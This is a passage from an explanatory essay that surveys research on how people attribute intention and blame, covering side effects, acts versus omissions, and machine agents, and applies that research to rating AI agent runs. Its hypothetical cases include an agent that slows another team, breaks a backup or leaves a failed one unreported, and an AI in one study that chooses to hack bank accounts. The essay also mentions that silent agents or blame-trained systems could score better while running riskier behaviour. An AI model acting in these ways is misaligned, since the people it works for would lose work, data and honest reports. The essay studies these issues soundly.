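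Uttich and Lombrozo (2010) argue in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions* that people are making a sensible inference about the decision-maker. Wearing an academic gown at a graduation ceremony reveals nothing about a speaker's taste in clothes, because the occasion requires it, but someone who wears one in a café must have their own reason. Similarly, almost anyone would approve a profitable program that also helps the environment, but approving one that harms it takes a motive strong enough to outweigh the usual reasons against it.

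For example, suppose there are 100 considerate agents and 100 indifferent ones. If a task would slow down another team, 10 of the considerate agents and 90 of the indifferent ones go ahead without asking, so an agent that went ahead is 90% likely to be indifferent. If the task would speed up the other team's work, all 200 go ahead, so an agent that went ahead is 50% likely to be indifferent.

To test their account, Uttich and Lombrozo kept the side effect the same and changed only the norm. Their chairman approves a program with a 25% chance of harming the environment, and the harm occurs. In one version, the industry standard allows such programs if the risk is below 45%; in the other, the risk must be below 5%. Among 431 people, agreement that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally averaged 4.42 out of 7 when he met the standard and 4.96 when he broke it. Breaking a norm also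 raised the ratings when the norm had no moral content, such as a convention about the color of a product.

They also asked students to play the assistant to a supervillain whose henchmen are supposed to do as much evil as possible. A henchman robs a bank, foreseeing that the robbery will make the townspeople sicker in one version and healthier in the other, and doesn't care either way. Students who assisted a superhero showed the usual asymmetry, rating harm as more intentional than help. Those who assisted the supervillain rated help as slightly more intentional, since helping people breaks a supervillain's rules. The experiment is clever, but only eight students read each version of each story, so the result needs a larger sample.

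Half a point on a seven-point scale is also small compared with the gap of 83 percentage points in Germany. Uttich and Lombrozo reply that participants presumably still thought it wrong to harm the environment, whatever the industry allowed, so the experiment varied only part of the norm. Other evidence is mixed. Papadopoulos's dissertation, *Testing the rational scientist model of the side-effect effect*, used psychiatric labels to change the norms that participants applied, and the first series of studies went against the account's predictions. Hernández-Conde and Vicente favor a norm-based explanation because their effect was largest for the environment, where the harm most clearly breaks a rule, and smallest for the city's looks. But their non-autistic participants' disapproval followed the same order, so a blame-based explanation would fit those results about as well.

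The philosopher Richard Holton has a related explanation, which Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) describe. On his account, you break a norm intentionally if you know you are breaking it, but you follow one intentionally only if it guides you. The chairman in the first story knew about the harm, so he caused it intentionally. In the second story, concern for the environment played no part in his decision, so he didn't help it intentionally.

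According to the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model, people react badly to a harm or to the person who caused it, want to blame that person, and then judge control and intention in ways that justify the blame. Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis explained judgments of negligence after bad outcomes similarly. As support for the model, Hernández-Conde and Vicente cite studies in which stirring up people's emotions made them more likely to call harmful side effects intentional. Another study they cite found a weaker effect among people who have trouble identifying their own emotions.

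But a desire to blame can't explain every case. Among autistic participants who read about the uglier city, 85% said the mayor made it uglier intentionally, but only 27% disapproved of the decision. So at least 58% called the effect intentional without disapproving, and they had little blame to justify. A product's color is also not an obvious reason to blame anyone.

The last explanation is that the yes-or-no question distorts people's answers. It gives them no way to say that the chairman harmed the environment knowingly but not on purpose, and answering "no" may feel like excusing him. In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (Guglielmo and Malle, 2010), participants chose among several descriptions of what he had done and rarely picked one that called the harm intentional. This gave Malle new support for the view that Knobe had abandoned. Cova and colleagues replied with a study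 in which the standard questions did not overstate how intentional people thought the side effect was. Both results could be right if people consider "intentionally" an acceptable description but "knowingly" a better one.

Schmidt-Petri and colleagues doubt that one explanation holds for everybody, since some people don't show the effect. The influence of norms has the most direct experimental support. The wording of the question probably matters too, and it is much easier to change than norms are.

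### Mistake or reasonable inference

These explanations have different implications for anyone who collects ratings. If Alicke is right, a rater who says that an agent meant to slow down another team is defending an emotional reaction, and a developer can learn little about the agent from the answer. If Uttich and Lombrozo are right, the same answer is useful to a developer, because the agent has shown that it will finish its task even when doing so harms others. That is a fact about the agent's priorities, however, so recording it as an intention to slow the team would misdescribe the run.

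If Knobe is right, the rater has made no mistake, but the developer may misread the answer. The developer wants to know what the agent was aiming at, but the rater's answer depends partly on whether the side effect was bad.

Each explanation also suggests a different remedy. If raters are responding to broken norms, a written policy on acceptable side effects should change their answers, because it tells them which norms apply. The students who assisted the supervillain suggest that people can judge by rules they don't share. Raters who are justifying blame might read the same policy and still find a reason to call the harm intentional. If the answer options are causing the problem, adding "knowingly, but not on purpose" to the form might remove much of it.

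### Rating the agent on the shared server

Suppose raters are scoring the agent that cleaned up a shared server to free space, knowing this would affect another team. The question "Did it mean to slow the other team down?" is the most likely to bring the asymmetry into their ratings, because it is essentially Knobe's question. It would be safer to ask separately whether the agent was trying to affect the other team and whether it expected to. The correct answers are "no" and "yes", whether the clean-up harmed the other team or helped it.

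Even asking raters what the agent expected may not fully remove the bias. Hernández-Conde and Vicente mention a theory that people think an action is more likely to cause harmful side effects than helpful ones. Asking raters to point to the line where the agent mentions the other team would leave less room for this bias.

Answers to "Was it careless?" are harder to predict, because these experiments didn't ask about carelessness. The agent noticed the effect in both versions, so it was equally attentive. But "careless" can also mean not caring who gets hurt, and that meaning fits only the harmful version. The outcome effect could also skew the answers. A form that needs to know whether the agent checked for side effects should ask that.

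On an overall question such as "How good was this run?", raters should score a run lower if it slowed a team down than if it sped the team up. The problem is if they deduct much more for an hour lost than they add for an hour gained. Knobe's figures for blame and praise suggest that they would, but those came from separate scales. Hernández-Conde and Vicente's non-autistic participants used a single scale to rate whether the chairman did the right thing, and their averages of −2.62 for harm and 1.63 for help were far less lopsided. But measuring how much each side effect moved the score would require a version in which the program has no side effect.

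A five-point scale could add an asymmetry of its own. If a clean-up with no side effects would get a 4, a rater can take off three points for harm but add only one for help.

Some questions will probably avoid the asymmetry almost entirely. A rater can check the record for how much space the agent freed, whether it wrote down the expected effect on the other team, and whether it asked that team before starting. The answers are the same whether the clean-up slowed the team's work or sped it up.

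## Experiments on acts and omissions: harm by doing judged worse than harm by allowing

The chairman in the side-effect stories acts, but people can also let harm happen by failing to act. In an example from Cushman and Young (2011), a doctor either gives a terminally ill patient a lethal injection or deliberately withholds treatment that would prolong the patient's life. People typically judge the injection worse, and the American Medical Association has taken the same position in the past. Philosophers call the principle behind this judgment the doctrine of doing and allowing, while psychologists call the judgment itself omission bias, which implies a mistake.

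### The tennis player who said nothing

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (1991), Spranca, Minsk and Baron gave 57 students a story about John West, the best player at his tennis club. John will play the professional Ivan Lendl in the final of the club tournament, where the winner gets $20,000 and the loser $10,000. While getting ready for dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the club's house dressing. If Ivan eats the dressing, a stomach ache will probably keep him up for much of the night, and John will have a chance of winning.

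At dinner, the waiter asks Ivan which dressing he wants. In one ending, John recommends the house dressing and Ivan orders it. In another, Ivan has already chosen the Italian dressing, and John persuades him to switch. In a third, Ivan orders the house dressing himself and John says nothing, although he realizes a warning would change Ivan's mind. In all three, Ivan gets his stomach ache and John wins. Three more endings are the same except that Ivan wins anyway.

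The students rated John's morality in all six endings, from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100. Thirty-seven of the 57 rated his silence as less immoral than either recommendation, and only one rated any silence as worse. Among those who made a distinction, the average gap was 28 points. In a second story, a witness to a car accident wants to protect the driver who caused it, and either lies to the police or tells them nothing. Thirty-nine students rated silence as less immoral, and nobody rated it as worse.

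Spranca and colleagues' students saw the endings side by side, wrote out their reasons and were paid by the hour, so they had no incentive to rush. In the experiments on moral luck, showing people both endings led most of them to judge the two mothers alike. The students also mostly ignored luck, and only nine rated John or the witness as worse when the plan succeeded. Yet most still preferred silence to a recommendation or a lie. For many people, then, omission bias is a considered opinion, so showing raters both versions of a case is unlikely to remove it.

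The tendency to judge harmful acts worse than harmful omissions is also less widespread than the side-effect effect. Spranca and colleagues found in most of their other experiments that most participants did not distinguish between acting and not acting. If raters of AI agents are divided in this way, some of the skew will appear as disagreement between raters, which the usual agreement checks can detect.

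### A smaller effect on a second try

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment online with 313 Americans in a preregistered study. Each person read only one ending of each story and answered comprehension questions before rating it. When Ivan lost the match, immorality ratings averaged 78 out of 100 if John had recommended the dressing and 64 if he had kept quiet. Across endings, the effect was close to medium in both stories (*d* = 0.45 for John and 0.47 for the witness). Participants also set higher compensation when the harm came from an act.

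Jamison and colleagues estimated the original effects at 1.21 and 1.46, about three times as large. The comparison is rough because they had to reconstruct those figures from counts and because the original students compared all the endings. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, a page in the same online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only replication of the 1991 study and as a success.

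John and the witness both want someone else to suffer, which makes them poor models for an AI agent tidying a server. One of Spranca and colleagues' medical cases is a closer match because nobody in it wants harm. A patient has an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure would remove that danger but has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. Forty-eight people rated treating and doing nothing, then rated them again with the risks swapped. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated treating an average of 16 points below doing nothing. In 13% of comparisons, they preferred doing nothing even though it was riskier, but they preferred the riskier treatment in only 2%.

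People's bias against action depends on the outcome. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) asked people to evaluate choices with known results. Participants always judged acts that led to the worse result more harshly than omissions that led to it. When the result was the better one, the gap shrank or reversed. Raters may therefore score an AI agent that intervenes lower than a passive one when things go badly, and sometimes higher when they go well.

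### Why silence looks better

When people explain why John's silence is less bad, they often say that he didn't cause the stomach ache. Of the 26 students who showed omission bias in the tennis story and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that John played a bigger causal role when he recommended the dressing, and that this was a good reason for judging him differently. Among 15 who showed no bias, 10 said his causal role was the same in both cases. But the students answered these questions after rating John's morality, so some may have been justifying a judgment they had already made.

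Spranca and colleagues object that John could have prevented the illness in every ending, and they think this is the sense of "cause" that matters for morality. Participants seemed to care more about what would have happened if the person had not been there. In another story, a soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one version, he notices that the antenna is pointing the wrong way and leaves it. In the other, he notices that he is standing in front of the antenna and stays put. He does nothing in both versions, but 14 of 27 people judged him worse when his body was blocking the signal.

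A second explanation is that harmful acts look more intentional than harmful omissions. Spranca and colleagues tested this by rewriting the tennis story so that John is about to recommend the house dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of 36 people, 33 said John's intention was the same as when he recommended it. Ten of those 33 still judged the recommendation more immoral than the silence, and none judged the silence worse. Perceived intention therefore can't explain the whole effect, although the bias was less common in this version than in the original.

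Intention may matter more to someone who sees only one version. Jamison and colleagues' participants agreed more strongly that the witness meant to harm the other driver when she lied than when she kept quiet (*d* = 0.58), though the difference for John was smaller (*d* = 0.28). Their measure of causation is harder to interpret because participants rated whether John *understood* that his behavior would affect Ivan, which is closer to foresight.

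A third possibility is that people judge by rules, and most rules forbid acts. More people recognize a rule against lying to the police than a rule that a witness must come forward. Willemsen and Reuter (2016), in *Is there really an omission effect?*, argue that earlier experiments did not match the rules that acts and omissions broke. Once they matched the rules, the effect disappeared, even when the person foresaw and intended the harm.

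Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, looked for the same pattern in a game played for real money. In one version, a player could press a red button to gain 40 units of the game's currency, which cost a victim 120. Two other players could then restore the victim's money by pressing a green button, at a total cost of 40. If the victim still lost the money, a bystander could propose fines, subject to the victim's approval.

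Bystanders proposed fining both the player who had taken the money and the players who had failed to restore it in 35% of such rounds, only the taker in 15%, and only those who had failed to restore it in 5%. When the researchers later asked 210 players about fairness, 51% thought it fairer to punish taking the money than failing to restore it, 30% thought the two equally fair to punish, and 19% thought it fairer to punish the failure. The players with the most lopsided views spent an estimated 2.6 units more on punishing an act than an omission, while those who thought both equally fair to punish spent only 0.6 more. This fits the explanation based on rules, though Handfield and colleagues acknowledge that players may have adjusted their views of fairness to match how they had already punished.

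In a second game, players agreed more strongly that pressing red had caused the loss (5.3 out of 7) than that withholding green had (4.4). Handfield and colleagues found no reliable link between this difference and punishment, but they had only 23 groups, too few to rule one out.

The last explanation is that people who do nothing leave little evidence that they chose to, so accusing them is risky because others may not support the accusation. In *The omission effect in moral cognition*, DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011) described people who could have rescued someone from death but instead pressed a button to "opt out", which clearly had no effect on the victim. Participants judged these people as harshly as those who had directly caused a death. Causation alone does not easily explain this result. Pressing the button showed that the person had made a choice, but it also involved a physical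 movement, which Spranca and colleagues had found to matter to some people.

Some evidence suggests that people act as if observers will judge them less harshly for inaction. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* describes an experiment by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban in which one player divided money with another. The players dividing the money more often let a selfish default stand when a third person could punish them.

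All four explanations may be partly right, since they overlap in ordinary cases. The rule-based explanation looks the most useful for predicting ratings, because it implies that the effect should disappear under certain conditions, and Willemsen and Reuter found that the effect did disappear under them.

### When the job is to act

Rules that require people to act usually come with a role or a promise. In an example from Handfield and colleagues, plants die because nobody watered them. Everyone failed to water them, but people blame the death on Bob, who had promised to do it. A duty can therefore weaken two of the excuses for an omission at once, because the omission then breaks a rule and also looks more like a cause.

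In *Social roles and the moral judgment of acts and omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) varied whether the person in a story was, for example, the victim's friend or a stranger, or the victim's superior or equal. In three experiments, people judged harmful acts such as lying to be worse than equivalent omissions such as withholding the truth, but the difference was smaller when the relationship carried more responsibility. Haidt and Baron suggest that in those relationships people pay more attention to what happened to the victim than to which rule the person broke.

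The evidence that a duty can make omissions look worse than acts is weaker. A few participants in Spranca and colleagues' study preferred treatment because they thought it was better to do something than to wait for an epidemic. The researchers suggest that this intuition might prevail where people expect action, but they did not test this.

Roles also affect blame in ways that have little to do with a specific duty. In *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) gave 209 people a story in which a company installs a cheaper part that raises its emissions. Participants blamed the manager more than the technician even when the technician made the decision, although they saw the two as about equally responsible for causing the harm. The experiment did not compare acts with omissions, but it suggests that a person's rank can raise or lower blame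 regardless of what they did.

### Why it may not be a bias

Spranca and colleagues call the effect a bias because they assume that doing harm is morally the same as allowing it when intention, knowledge and consequences are equal, an assumption many philosophers reject.

Defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that causing harm is worse than allowing it, argue mainly from what people can demand of one another. Everyone can avoid harming others, but no one can prevent all the harms they could prevent individually. If allowing a death were as bad as causing one, a person who kept both kidneys while a stranger died for lack of one would be as bad as someone who killed a stranger to take a kidney. The doctrine leaves people room to live their own lives and protects them from being used to save others.

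There are also practical arguments for judging acts more harshly. Spranca and colleagues accept that, in everyday life, omissions often come from ignorance and acts usually show more effort and worse motives. Handfield and colleagues add that punishing acts can be more efficient. If there is litter on a beach, one person probably dropped it but dozens walked past without picking it up, so punishing the person who dropped it takes far less work. In their game, however, bystanders still preferred to punish acts when two people had taken money and only one had failed to restore it, so efficiency explains at most a little of the players' behavior.

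Consequentialists, who judge choices by their expected results, reply that these arguments support only a rule of thumb. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that acts and omissions differ mainly in how many movements would produce the result. John has only a few ways to recommend a dressing and countless ways to fail to warn Ivan about it, and it is hard to see why that number should matter morally. Consequentialists also say that the doctrine is convenient for people who would rather not help, and that the examples used to defend it often contain other differences. If a dictator will kill ten prisoners unless you shoot one, refusing may be right because giving in would encourage future dictators, even if acts and omissions are morally equal.

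Much of the dispute is about how much weight intuitions about particular cases deserve. Spranca and colleagues think the defenders' arguments rest on such intuitions, which may be biased. A defender can answer that any moral theory has to start from some judgments that seem right. Spranca and colleagues concede that people might make better decisions overall by following the distinction consistently than by trying to calculate consequences, although they doubt it.

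The medical case is harder to defend than the tennis story. Someone who chooses a 20% risk of brain damage over a 15% risk just to avoid acting leaves the patient worse off. Patients who make that choice for themselves act against their own interests.

### The broken backup

In the backup case, the agent either deletes a folder knowing that this will stop the nightly backup, or sees that the backup has already failed and doesn't mention it. In both versions, it knows enough to prevent the company's loss.

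If the company hired the agent only to free space, a rater has some reason to judge the silence less harshly, because the company may not want agents to repair things that nobody asked them to touch. But this excuses the agent only for leaving the backup broken. Reporting the failure would have taken one line in the final message, so it is hard to argue that a duty to help would demand too much here.

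If the company assigned the agent to watch the system, the case for leniency is weaker still, because the agent's whole job is to notice and report failures. Without the agent, the company might have given that job to an employee or a simple alarm, and either could have reported the failure. This weakens the excuse that the backup would have failed even without the agent, as the soldier's antenna would have pointed the wrong way without the soldier. The argument from efficiency also no longer applies, because a single, easily identified agent was responsible for watching.

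Haidt and Baron's results suggest that raters would judge silence less leniently once they knew about this duty. It is less certain that they would treat an instruction to software as they treat a promise or a friendship. Raters might also see the agent as similar to the technician in Willemsen and colleagues' story and blame whoever set it up. Telling raters exactly what the agent was responsible for would at least give them a rule to apply.

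### A run with nothing to see

Omissions are also harder to notice in the first place. If an agent breaks a backup, the record contains the command that broke it, but if it ignores a failed backup, the record may contain only a warning among thousands of lines of output, followed by ordinary work. To notice the omission, a rater has to think of something the agent should have done and then check that the agent didn't do it.

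Raters seem likely to overlook many omissions for this reason, but this is an inference from how records of runs look. The closest parallel in research on people comes from DeScioli and colleagues, but their experiments addressed a different problem. Their participants always knew that the person had failed to help, and the experiments varied the evidence that the person had chosen not to.

Raters could under-penalize omissions more by missing them than by judging them leniently. Suppose raters spot 90% of broken backups and take off two points for each, but spot only 40% of ignored failures and take off 1.5 points for each. The average deduction is 1.8 points for breaking a backup and 0.6 for ignoring a failure. If raters took off two points for every ignored failure they spotted, the average deduction for ignoring one would still be only 0.8.

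An agent's written reasoning could reduce both problems. If the agent wrote that the backup had failed but was not part of its task, raters would have evidence that it noticed the failure and chose to move on, much as pressing the "opt out" button shows a choice. They might then judge the agent as harshly for not reporting the failure as for breaking the backup itself. An agent that saw the same warning and wrote nothing about it could get a better score.

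## Experiments in which the agent is a machine

The experiments described so far were about people, such as chairmen, mothers and tennis players, but raters of AI agents judge software. Over the past decade or so, researchers have run similar experiments about robots and AI systems. Usually, some participants read a short story, called a vignette, about a person, while others read a version with a few words changed so that a machine does the same thing. All three habits appear for machines in some of these experiments and weaken or reverse in others, often because of details that look minor.

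### Blamed for results, or excused by them

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reports dozens of such comparisons. The researchers randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about either a person or a machine, with 150 to 200 people for each version of a scenario. Their main conclusion is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

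*Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo's article in Scientific American, describes a statistical model that predicts how wrong participants thought an action was from how harmful and how intentional they thought it was. Wrongness ratings for machines rose almost entirely with perceived harm, while ratings for people rose most when harm and intention were both high. Participants therefore forgave a person who caused an accident more readily than a machine that caused the same one. But they judged people more harshly than machines for plagiarism and biased hiring, where intent is harder to rule out.

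Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found nearly the reverse. Their 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In one ending, a dry season leaves the fertilizer undiluted and many people fall seriously ill. In the other, heavy rain dilutes it and nobody's health suffers.

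Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution had by far the largest effect on blame. Surprisingly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. Their January 2021 preprint and the version published that October both report the effect, with the same participants and statistics, but only the published abstract mentions it.

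The evidence for a true reversal is weak. Each version of the story had only about 43 readers. The difference in blame was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = .047, where the usual cutoff is .05) and not significant when it didn't know (*p* = .078). The evidence is much stronger that the ending affected blame for the robot differently from blame for the employee and the company (*p* < .001). It seems fairly safe to conclude that the bad ending didn't increase blame for the robot, but not that it reduced it.

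Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), then used a similar story with 347 people and found no reliable effect of the ending on blame for the robot (*p* = .42). This time Jarvis knew only of a 20% chance of pollution, whereas in the earlier story the fertilizer was sure to pollute and the severity depended on the weather. By contrast, in a study by Hong that Stuart and Kneer also cite, people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the gap grew with the amount of harm.

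### Why both findings could be right

Stuart and Kneer tested the effect of outcomes more directly than Hidalgo and colleagues did, because they kept the decision the same and changed only the weather. Hidalgo and colleagues' model relates one rating to two others across scenarios that differ in many ways besides their endings, so it does not isolate the effect of luck. Participants who think an action did great harm tend to call it wrong, and this link is stronger when the agent is a machine.

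The two teams' conclusions also concern different judgments. Hidalgo and colleagues modeled wrongness, while the inverse outcome effect is about blame. Someone can think a machine's action was terrible and still hold a person responsible for it. Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants looked past the robot for a human who was really responsible once people had fallen ill, but had no reason to look when nobody was hurt. The preprint adds that blame can serve as a lesson. People may want to correct the robot after a lucky escape, but may want to correct whoever put it in charge after a disaster.

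The follow-up experiment gives this idea a little support. Participants also judged the farming company, and the ending slightly changed how wrong they thought it was for the company to use the robot (*p* = .029). The ending did not reliably change any rating of the robot. A better test would vary both the ending and whether the story mentions a responsible human, but nobody has done this yet.

If the explanation is right, the wording of a rating form matters in a way that research on people would not predict. When an agent deletes a folder an accountant needs, a question about blame might hide part of the damage, because raters blame the company for that part, while a question about wrongness might exaggerate the agent's error. Stuart and Kneer warn that an AI system trained on people's blame could learn to prefer situations in which it knowingly runs a higher risk of harming them. That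 would follow if the reversal were real, but their data are only weak evidence for it.

### How much of a mind people see

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) tested whether people judge a machine more like a person when it seems to have more of a mind. It distinguished agency, the ability to plan and act, from experience, the ability to feel. Each of 625 people in the United Kingdom read a description of Alice, who was either a person or one of four machines that combined high or low agency with high or low experience. The participants then rated Alice's conduct in nine scenarios, most of them from Hidalgo and colleagues' book. In one, Alice swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian.

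Their model, like the one in the book, predicts wrongness (*W*) from perceived harm (*H*) and perceived intention (*I*), all on scales from 0 to 1:

- Person: *W* = 0.161 + 0.204*H* + 0.372*I* + 0.226*HI*
- Machine with low agency: *W* = 0.198 + 0.380*H* + 0.222*I*
- Machine with high agency: *W* = 0.198 + 0.215*H* + 0.222*I* + 0.310*HI*

The last term in the first and third equations is the wrongness added when harm and intention occur together. Putting in the most extreme values shows how the judgments differ.

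| Type of act | Person | Machine with low agency | Machine with high agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, no intention | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Severe harm, full intention | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The model predicts that people will judge a simple machine more harshly than a person for a pure accident and less harshly for deliberate harm. Most of that difference disappears when the machine seems able to plan and to tell right from wrong (agency). Describing the machine as able to feel (experience) had no consistent effect. These predictions are for the extremes of the scale, where there were probably few actual ratings, since the typical participant rated intention at only 0.2. Zhang and colleagues also note that agency may have mattered more than experience simply because every scenario was about something Alice did.

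Kneer and Stuart looked for the point at which people begin to call a machine reckless, meaning that it knowingly runs a serious risk. Their simplest version of Jarvis had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A middle version had all of these concepts and could work out what people were thinking. The most advanced version also had something like emotions. In every version of the story, Jarvis was aware of the 20% risk.

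Participants nevertheless gave the simplest robot much lower ratings for knowing that it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it much less. The other two robots got similar ratings, so adding emotions made no reliable difference. Participants judged all three robots' actions to be about equally wrong. The middle robot differed from the simplest in several ways, so it is hard to say whether its concepts or its insight into other minds led participants to blame it more.

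An AI agent that writes fluent plans probably looks more like Zhang and colleagues' high-agency machine than like an excavator. If so, the experiments on people are a better guide to how raters judge it than the slogan about outcomes suggests. Raters could also judge the same agent differently depending on how much of its planning they can see. In a related study described by Stuart and Kneer, van der Woerdt and Haselager found that people blamed robots more for failures that seemed to come from a lack of effort than from a lack of ability. Raters may react the same way when they read that an agent considered checking a folder and decided not to bother.

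### Side effects, looks and wording

The side-effect effect was weaker for the corporation ACME than for the chairman, so it might be weaker for machines too. Kegel and Ghanem (2024), in *You Did That on Purpose!*, tested this with a person, a humanoid robot (roughly human in shape but plainly a machine) and an android (built to look like a person). They found the effect for the person and the android, but not for the humanoid robot.

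Kegel and Ghanem conclude that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like. This fits Zhang and colleagues' results, but finding a significant effect for one robot and not for another doesn't by itself show that the effect differs between them. Kegel and Ghanem also used mediation analysis to test whether existing explanations of the effect could account for ratings of the android, and none could. In research on people, Cova and colleagues had found that moral evaluations explained part of the effect. People may reach similar answers about androids through a different process, although measurement error could also hide a shared one.

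Most AI agents have no body, so how they are described is likely to matter more than how they look. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments using stories that described what a robot or a person was thinking. Given those descriptions, participants held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but did not rate the bad ones as more intentional. For the person, they rated both responsibility and intentionality higher when the consequences were bad.

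The researchers then removed the descriptions of mental states and made the question about responsibility clearer. The asymmetry reversed for both robots and people, and participants gave more praise and saw more intention when the consequences were good. The researchers suggest that people assume the best when a story doesn't mention a guilty state of mind. In *Robots as Moral Agents*, a thesis on the same topic, O'Reilly (2025) concludes that how someone describes a machine's behavior could influence how much intent and responsibility the public sees in it.

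An agent often supplies this narration itself. Suppose the agent on the shared server writes, "This will slow the other team down, but my task is to free space." The rater then has a first-person description of a mental state. A second agent that runs the same commands without comment gives the rater something closer to the stripped-down story. Based on these results, raters would hold the first agent more responsible for slowing the team down than for speeding it up, and might do the reverse for the second. Two agents could therefore get different scores for identical work because one of them explains itself. No experiment described here tested this with real runs.

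### A robot at the switch

Research on acts and omissions by machines has mostly used versions of the trolley problem. In a 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues, a runaway train is about to kill four miners, and a repairman or a repair robot can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. People blamed the repairman more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot more for leaving it alone.

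*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) repeated the test three times, mostly with drawings of the repairman, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI system. The table shows how much more blame participants gave for acting than for not acting, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 100. A negative number means more blame for not acting.

| Experiment | Extra blame for acting: repairman | Extra blame for acting: robot (mechanical where pictured) |
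|---|---|---|
| First (633 people; neutral wording) | 20.1 | −7.4 |
| Second (941 people) | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| Third (423 people), without pictures | 30.7 | about 0 |
| Third, with pictures | 17.7 | −5.1 |

Malle and Scheutz report that the second experiment failed to replicate the first. The third is less convincing than it looks. Without pictures, the difference between robot and repairman has a reported *p*-value of .031, but the test statistic gives that value only for a one-sided test. With pictures, the *p*-value was .08. Even in the first experiment, the effect disappeared when the story said that the agent would "direct the train toward the single miner". Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the 2015 test with 200 people and found a slight difference in the same direction that was not significant. The difference was stronger when they made the person on the track a relative of the agent.

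People are probably somewhat more willing to let a machine than a human sacrifice one person to save four, but the effect is small and not robust. Omission bias concerns equal harms, whereas here three more people die if the machine does nothing, so the effect is not quite the reverse of that bias. People who blame the machine for not acting may simply expect machines to choose the option with fewer deaths.

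The results for the stationary AI are more relevant to agents that run on a server. Participants blamed it more for acting than for not acting, as they did the repairman and the humanoid robot. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people had no clear picture of what "an AI" was and relied on their general sense of right and wrong. These results give no reason to expect omission bias to disappear when raters judge software.

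Malle and Scheutz also asked participants how trustworthy, reliable, intelligent and well liked each agent was. In the first experiment, participants rated agents who diverted the train higher on these qualities than agents who did nothing. This held for the repairman too, although they blamed him more for diverting the train than for doing nothing. Ratings of blame could therefore favor inaction while ratings of capability or trustworthiness favor action, even when the same people give both.

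Some participants rejected the idea of blaming a machine. In the first experiment, 35.5% said that an artificial agent was not a proper target of blame, and many of them set the scale to zero. Only 16.9% objected to calling its action morally wrong. In the third experiment, among participants who saw pictures, 45% rejected blame for the AI and 26% for the robots. An average blame score for a machine thus combines mild blame with refusals to blame, and researchers can't tell the two apart unless they ask participants for their reasons.

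### Who else is in the story

A machine's rating also depends on the people around it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies about an AI system, a user and hacked bank accounts. In the basic version, the user asks the AI to make money, and the AI decides by itself to hack the accounts. Other versions changed who chose the goal and who chose the method, or swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instruction and the person carried it out. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

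| What happens | Blame for the AI | Blame for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hacking, AI does it | 47 | 87 |
| Person asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| AI orders the hacking, person does it | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses hacking | 25 | 94 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the method, but their blame did not increase further when it also chose the goal. Carro and Lagnado attribute the increase to autonomy. When the AI only followed orders, participants treated it more like a tool, although it carried out the same crime.

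Participants also blamed people more than the AI for doing the same thing. A person who followed an order to hack accounts received a blame rating of 87, and an AI that followed the same order received 47. The gap is worrying for safety ratings, because an agent that carries out a plainly harmful instruction has failed in an important way. Raters who put most of the blame on the user may deduct too little from the agent's score. A rating form could reduce this problem by asking whether the agent should have refused, without mentioning blame.

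In the fourth study, the AI's developer had either ignored safety tests or failed to run them, and participants saw the developer as a major cause of the losses. Compared with the earlier study, they rated the user as less of a cause, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, while the language model got 70 and the tool 79. Adding parties reduced the user's blame even though participants had not been told to divide a fixed amount.

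The evidence that blame moves from companies to their machines is less clear. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people excuse a company somewhat when it uses a more sophisticated robot. Their participants rated the company as less reckless and its decision as less wrong, but the difference in blame was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .055). Hidalgo and colleagues found that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command. The two findings may be compatible, since people could hold a company more responsible for a machine than for an employee, but less responsible for a sophisticated machine than for a crude one.

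### When people see both cases

Most participants in the experiment on the two mothers judged them alike after reading both endings, but the difference between judgments of people and machines seems harder to remove. In *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022) collected real encounters in which participants in earlier research said an AI had done something wrong, and wrote nearly identical versions with a human wrongdoer. Participants rated the humans' behavior as more wrong and more intentional than the AIs', and blamed the humans more.

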